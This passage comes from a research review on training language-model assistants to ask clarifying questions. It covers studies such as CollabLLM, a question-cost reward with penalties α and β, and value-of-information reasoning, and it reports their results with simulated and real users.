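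With 100 demonstrations, the naive teacher and pragmatic learner did better than the pedagogic teacher and literal learner. This order differs from the one Milli and Dragan proved, but their pragmatic robot assumes that the person is teaching. This learner assumes nothing about the teacher and only changes its own habits, so a teacher who isn't trying to inform it can't mislead it. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither agent has a model of the other. The teaching also didn't emerge from a shared reward, because the designers rewarded it directly with the extra point, as the designers of the legible robot arm did with their score.

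### Rewarding what a question leads to

*AssistanceZero* ends with a proposal for training language models in the same way. Each message would be a move, and the hidden objective would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the person, and another, which could see the description, would judge the result. Ordinary RLHF usually rewards a single reply, so it does little to encourage questions whose benefit comes later. *CollabLLM* (2025) addresses this by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewarding the reply according to how those simulated conversations turn out.

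*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) came close to carrying out the whole proposal. Its assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, writes descriptions for an image generator. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description, and its reward was the share of the missing details that appeared in its final description.

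In training, the assistant asked one question per missing detail unless the user ran out of patience. It wasn't rewarded simply for asking, but it also didn't decide whether to ask. When it could ask questions, it recovered 28% of the missing details before training and 78% afterwards. When it couldn't, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

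It was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When the researchers let it choose, it asked too few, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the version and the user. Training it with impatient simulated users didn't make it better at handling them.

The researchers then had 76 people try to recreate a photograph they could see, half of the time with the trained assistant and half with the untrained one. Both assistants kept asking questions until the person stopped answering or reached 15 questions. With the trained assistant, people answered fewer questions (2.8 on average, compared with 4.9) and their results came closer to the photograph. The average gain in image similarity during the conversation was nearly twice as large, though small in absolute terms (0.016 compared with 0.0085, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). The trained assistant's questions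 were about 21 words longer, so people read and wrote more overall, but they finished about a minute and a half sooner.

*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning works better than imitation. On a writing task, a model scored 0.50 before training, 0.65 after learning to ask questions through reinforcement learning, and 0.46 after fine-tuning on example conversations that contained questions.

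### Putting a price on each question

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to decide whether a question is worthwhile. Someone who asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won could mean the men's team or the women's. The assistant can guess, answer for both teams, or ask. Its reward is

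accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (words in the answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the assistant sees α and β at the start of each conversation. For each request, the researchers sampled many conversations with a simulated user and found which course of action had the highest average reward over all the possible meanings. They then fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that followed that course. Averaging prevents the model from learning from lucky guesses. The robot in an assistance game also averages over the objectives it thinks possible, but here the averaging happens only in training, and the finished model keeps no explicit belief.

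The table shows how often three models asked a question on a set of such requests. The trained model is Gemma 2 9B, a small model by today's standards, and the others are larger models from 2025 that only had the reward explained to them:

| Penalty per question (α) | Trained Gemma 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 24% | 34% |
| 2 | 43% | 34% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 50% | 22% |

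As the penalty for asking questions rose, the trained model asked fewer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more. Gemini 3 Flash also asked fewer, but the change was small.

On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained model asked in 43% of conversations and scored 66 for accuracy. The original model scored 52 when it always answered directly and 63 when it always asked first. Asking therefore raised the original model's accuracy by about 10 points, which is well above a penalty of 2 for asking but below a penalty of 20. When the request was already clear, asking first lowered its accuracy from 72 to 69, so asking was a mistake even without a penalty. Fine-tuning on direct answers alone raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 52 to 58, so part of the trained model's gain did not come from asking.

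### A belief the assistant can consult

The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* needs no training and keeps an explicit belief about what the user wants. A language model generates several guesses and scores how well each fits the conversation. For a possible question, the assistant simulates the answer under each guess, updates the scores and estimates how much better it would do with the answer. It then weighs that improvement against the penalties for asking.

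In a simulated household, the assistant had to cook meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. It satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose preferences appeared in its examples and 56% for other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. A version of the assistant with no examples satisfied about half, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

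On ambiguous factual questions, the researchers compared the assistant that valued information by its use with a version that valued information for its own sake. That version was about as accurate, but with one of the underlying models it asked more questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, only the assistant that valued information by its use relied on corrections enough to reduce the total number of questions and corrections. Reasoning models without an explicit belief did poorly at deciding whether to ask. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned for longer, it asked very few questions and apparently spent the extra effort on its answer rather than on checking whether it had understood the request.

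These results come from simulated users. The assistant looks only one question ahead, so it would miss a question that is useful only because it makes the next one possible.

*SpeakRL* (2025) takes the opposite approach and designs rewards to guide when and what a model asks. It reports a success rate 80% higher than the untrained model's and shorter conversations. Rewarding a model for its questions can quickly teach it to ask them, but the reward, like a legibility bonus, reflects the designers' judgement of when a question is useful. That judgement may be wrong for a particular user.

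An assistant can also avoid the problem by not trying to learn the objective. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only text that is easy to predict and leave the rest to the programmer. This assistant doesn't need to ask questions, and it rarely imposes a wrong guess. But the programmer has to write some parts that the assistant might have been able to write after asking one question.

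### Users who never volunteer anything

Most of these assistants learned from simulated users, so they learned to communicate with people who behave like the simulated ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) attributes part of the gap between training and real use to the fact that the user determines how a conversation continues after each reply.

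The simulated users also don't teach. The one that talks to Berant and colleagues' assistant has instructions not to reveal the full meaning of the request, and the one in the image study answers only what the assistant asks. This makes it easier to measure what the questions achieve, but it means the assistant has to ask for any further detail it needs.

Training on requests made by removing details from descriptions may also teach the assistant to misinterpret what people leave out. When Pranav M R and colleagues removed details, they were more likely to remove the more important ones, whereas a person who wants to be understood would mention those first. If someone asks for a picture of a family at breakfast and says nothing about the table, a pragmatic assistant should conclude that the table probably doesn't matter much, but an assistant trained on these requests has reason to conclude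 that it might. The trained assistant still helped people who wrote their own requests, but it may have asked them about things they had left out on purpose.
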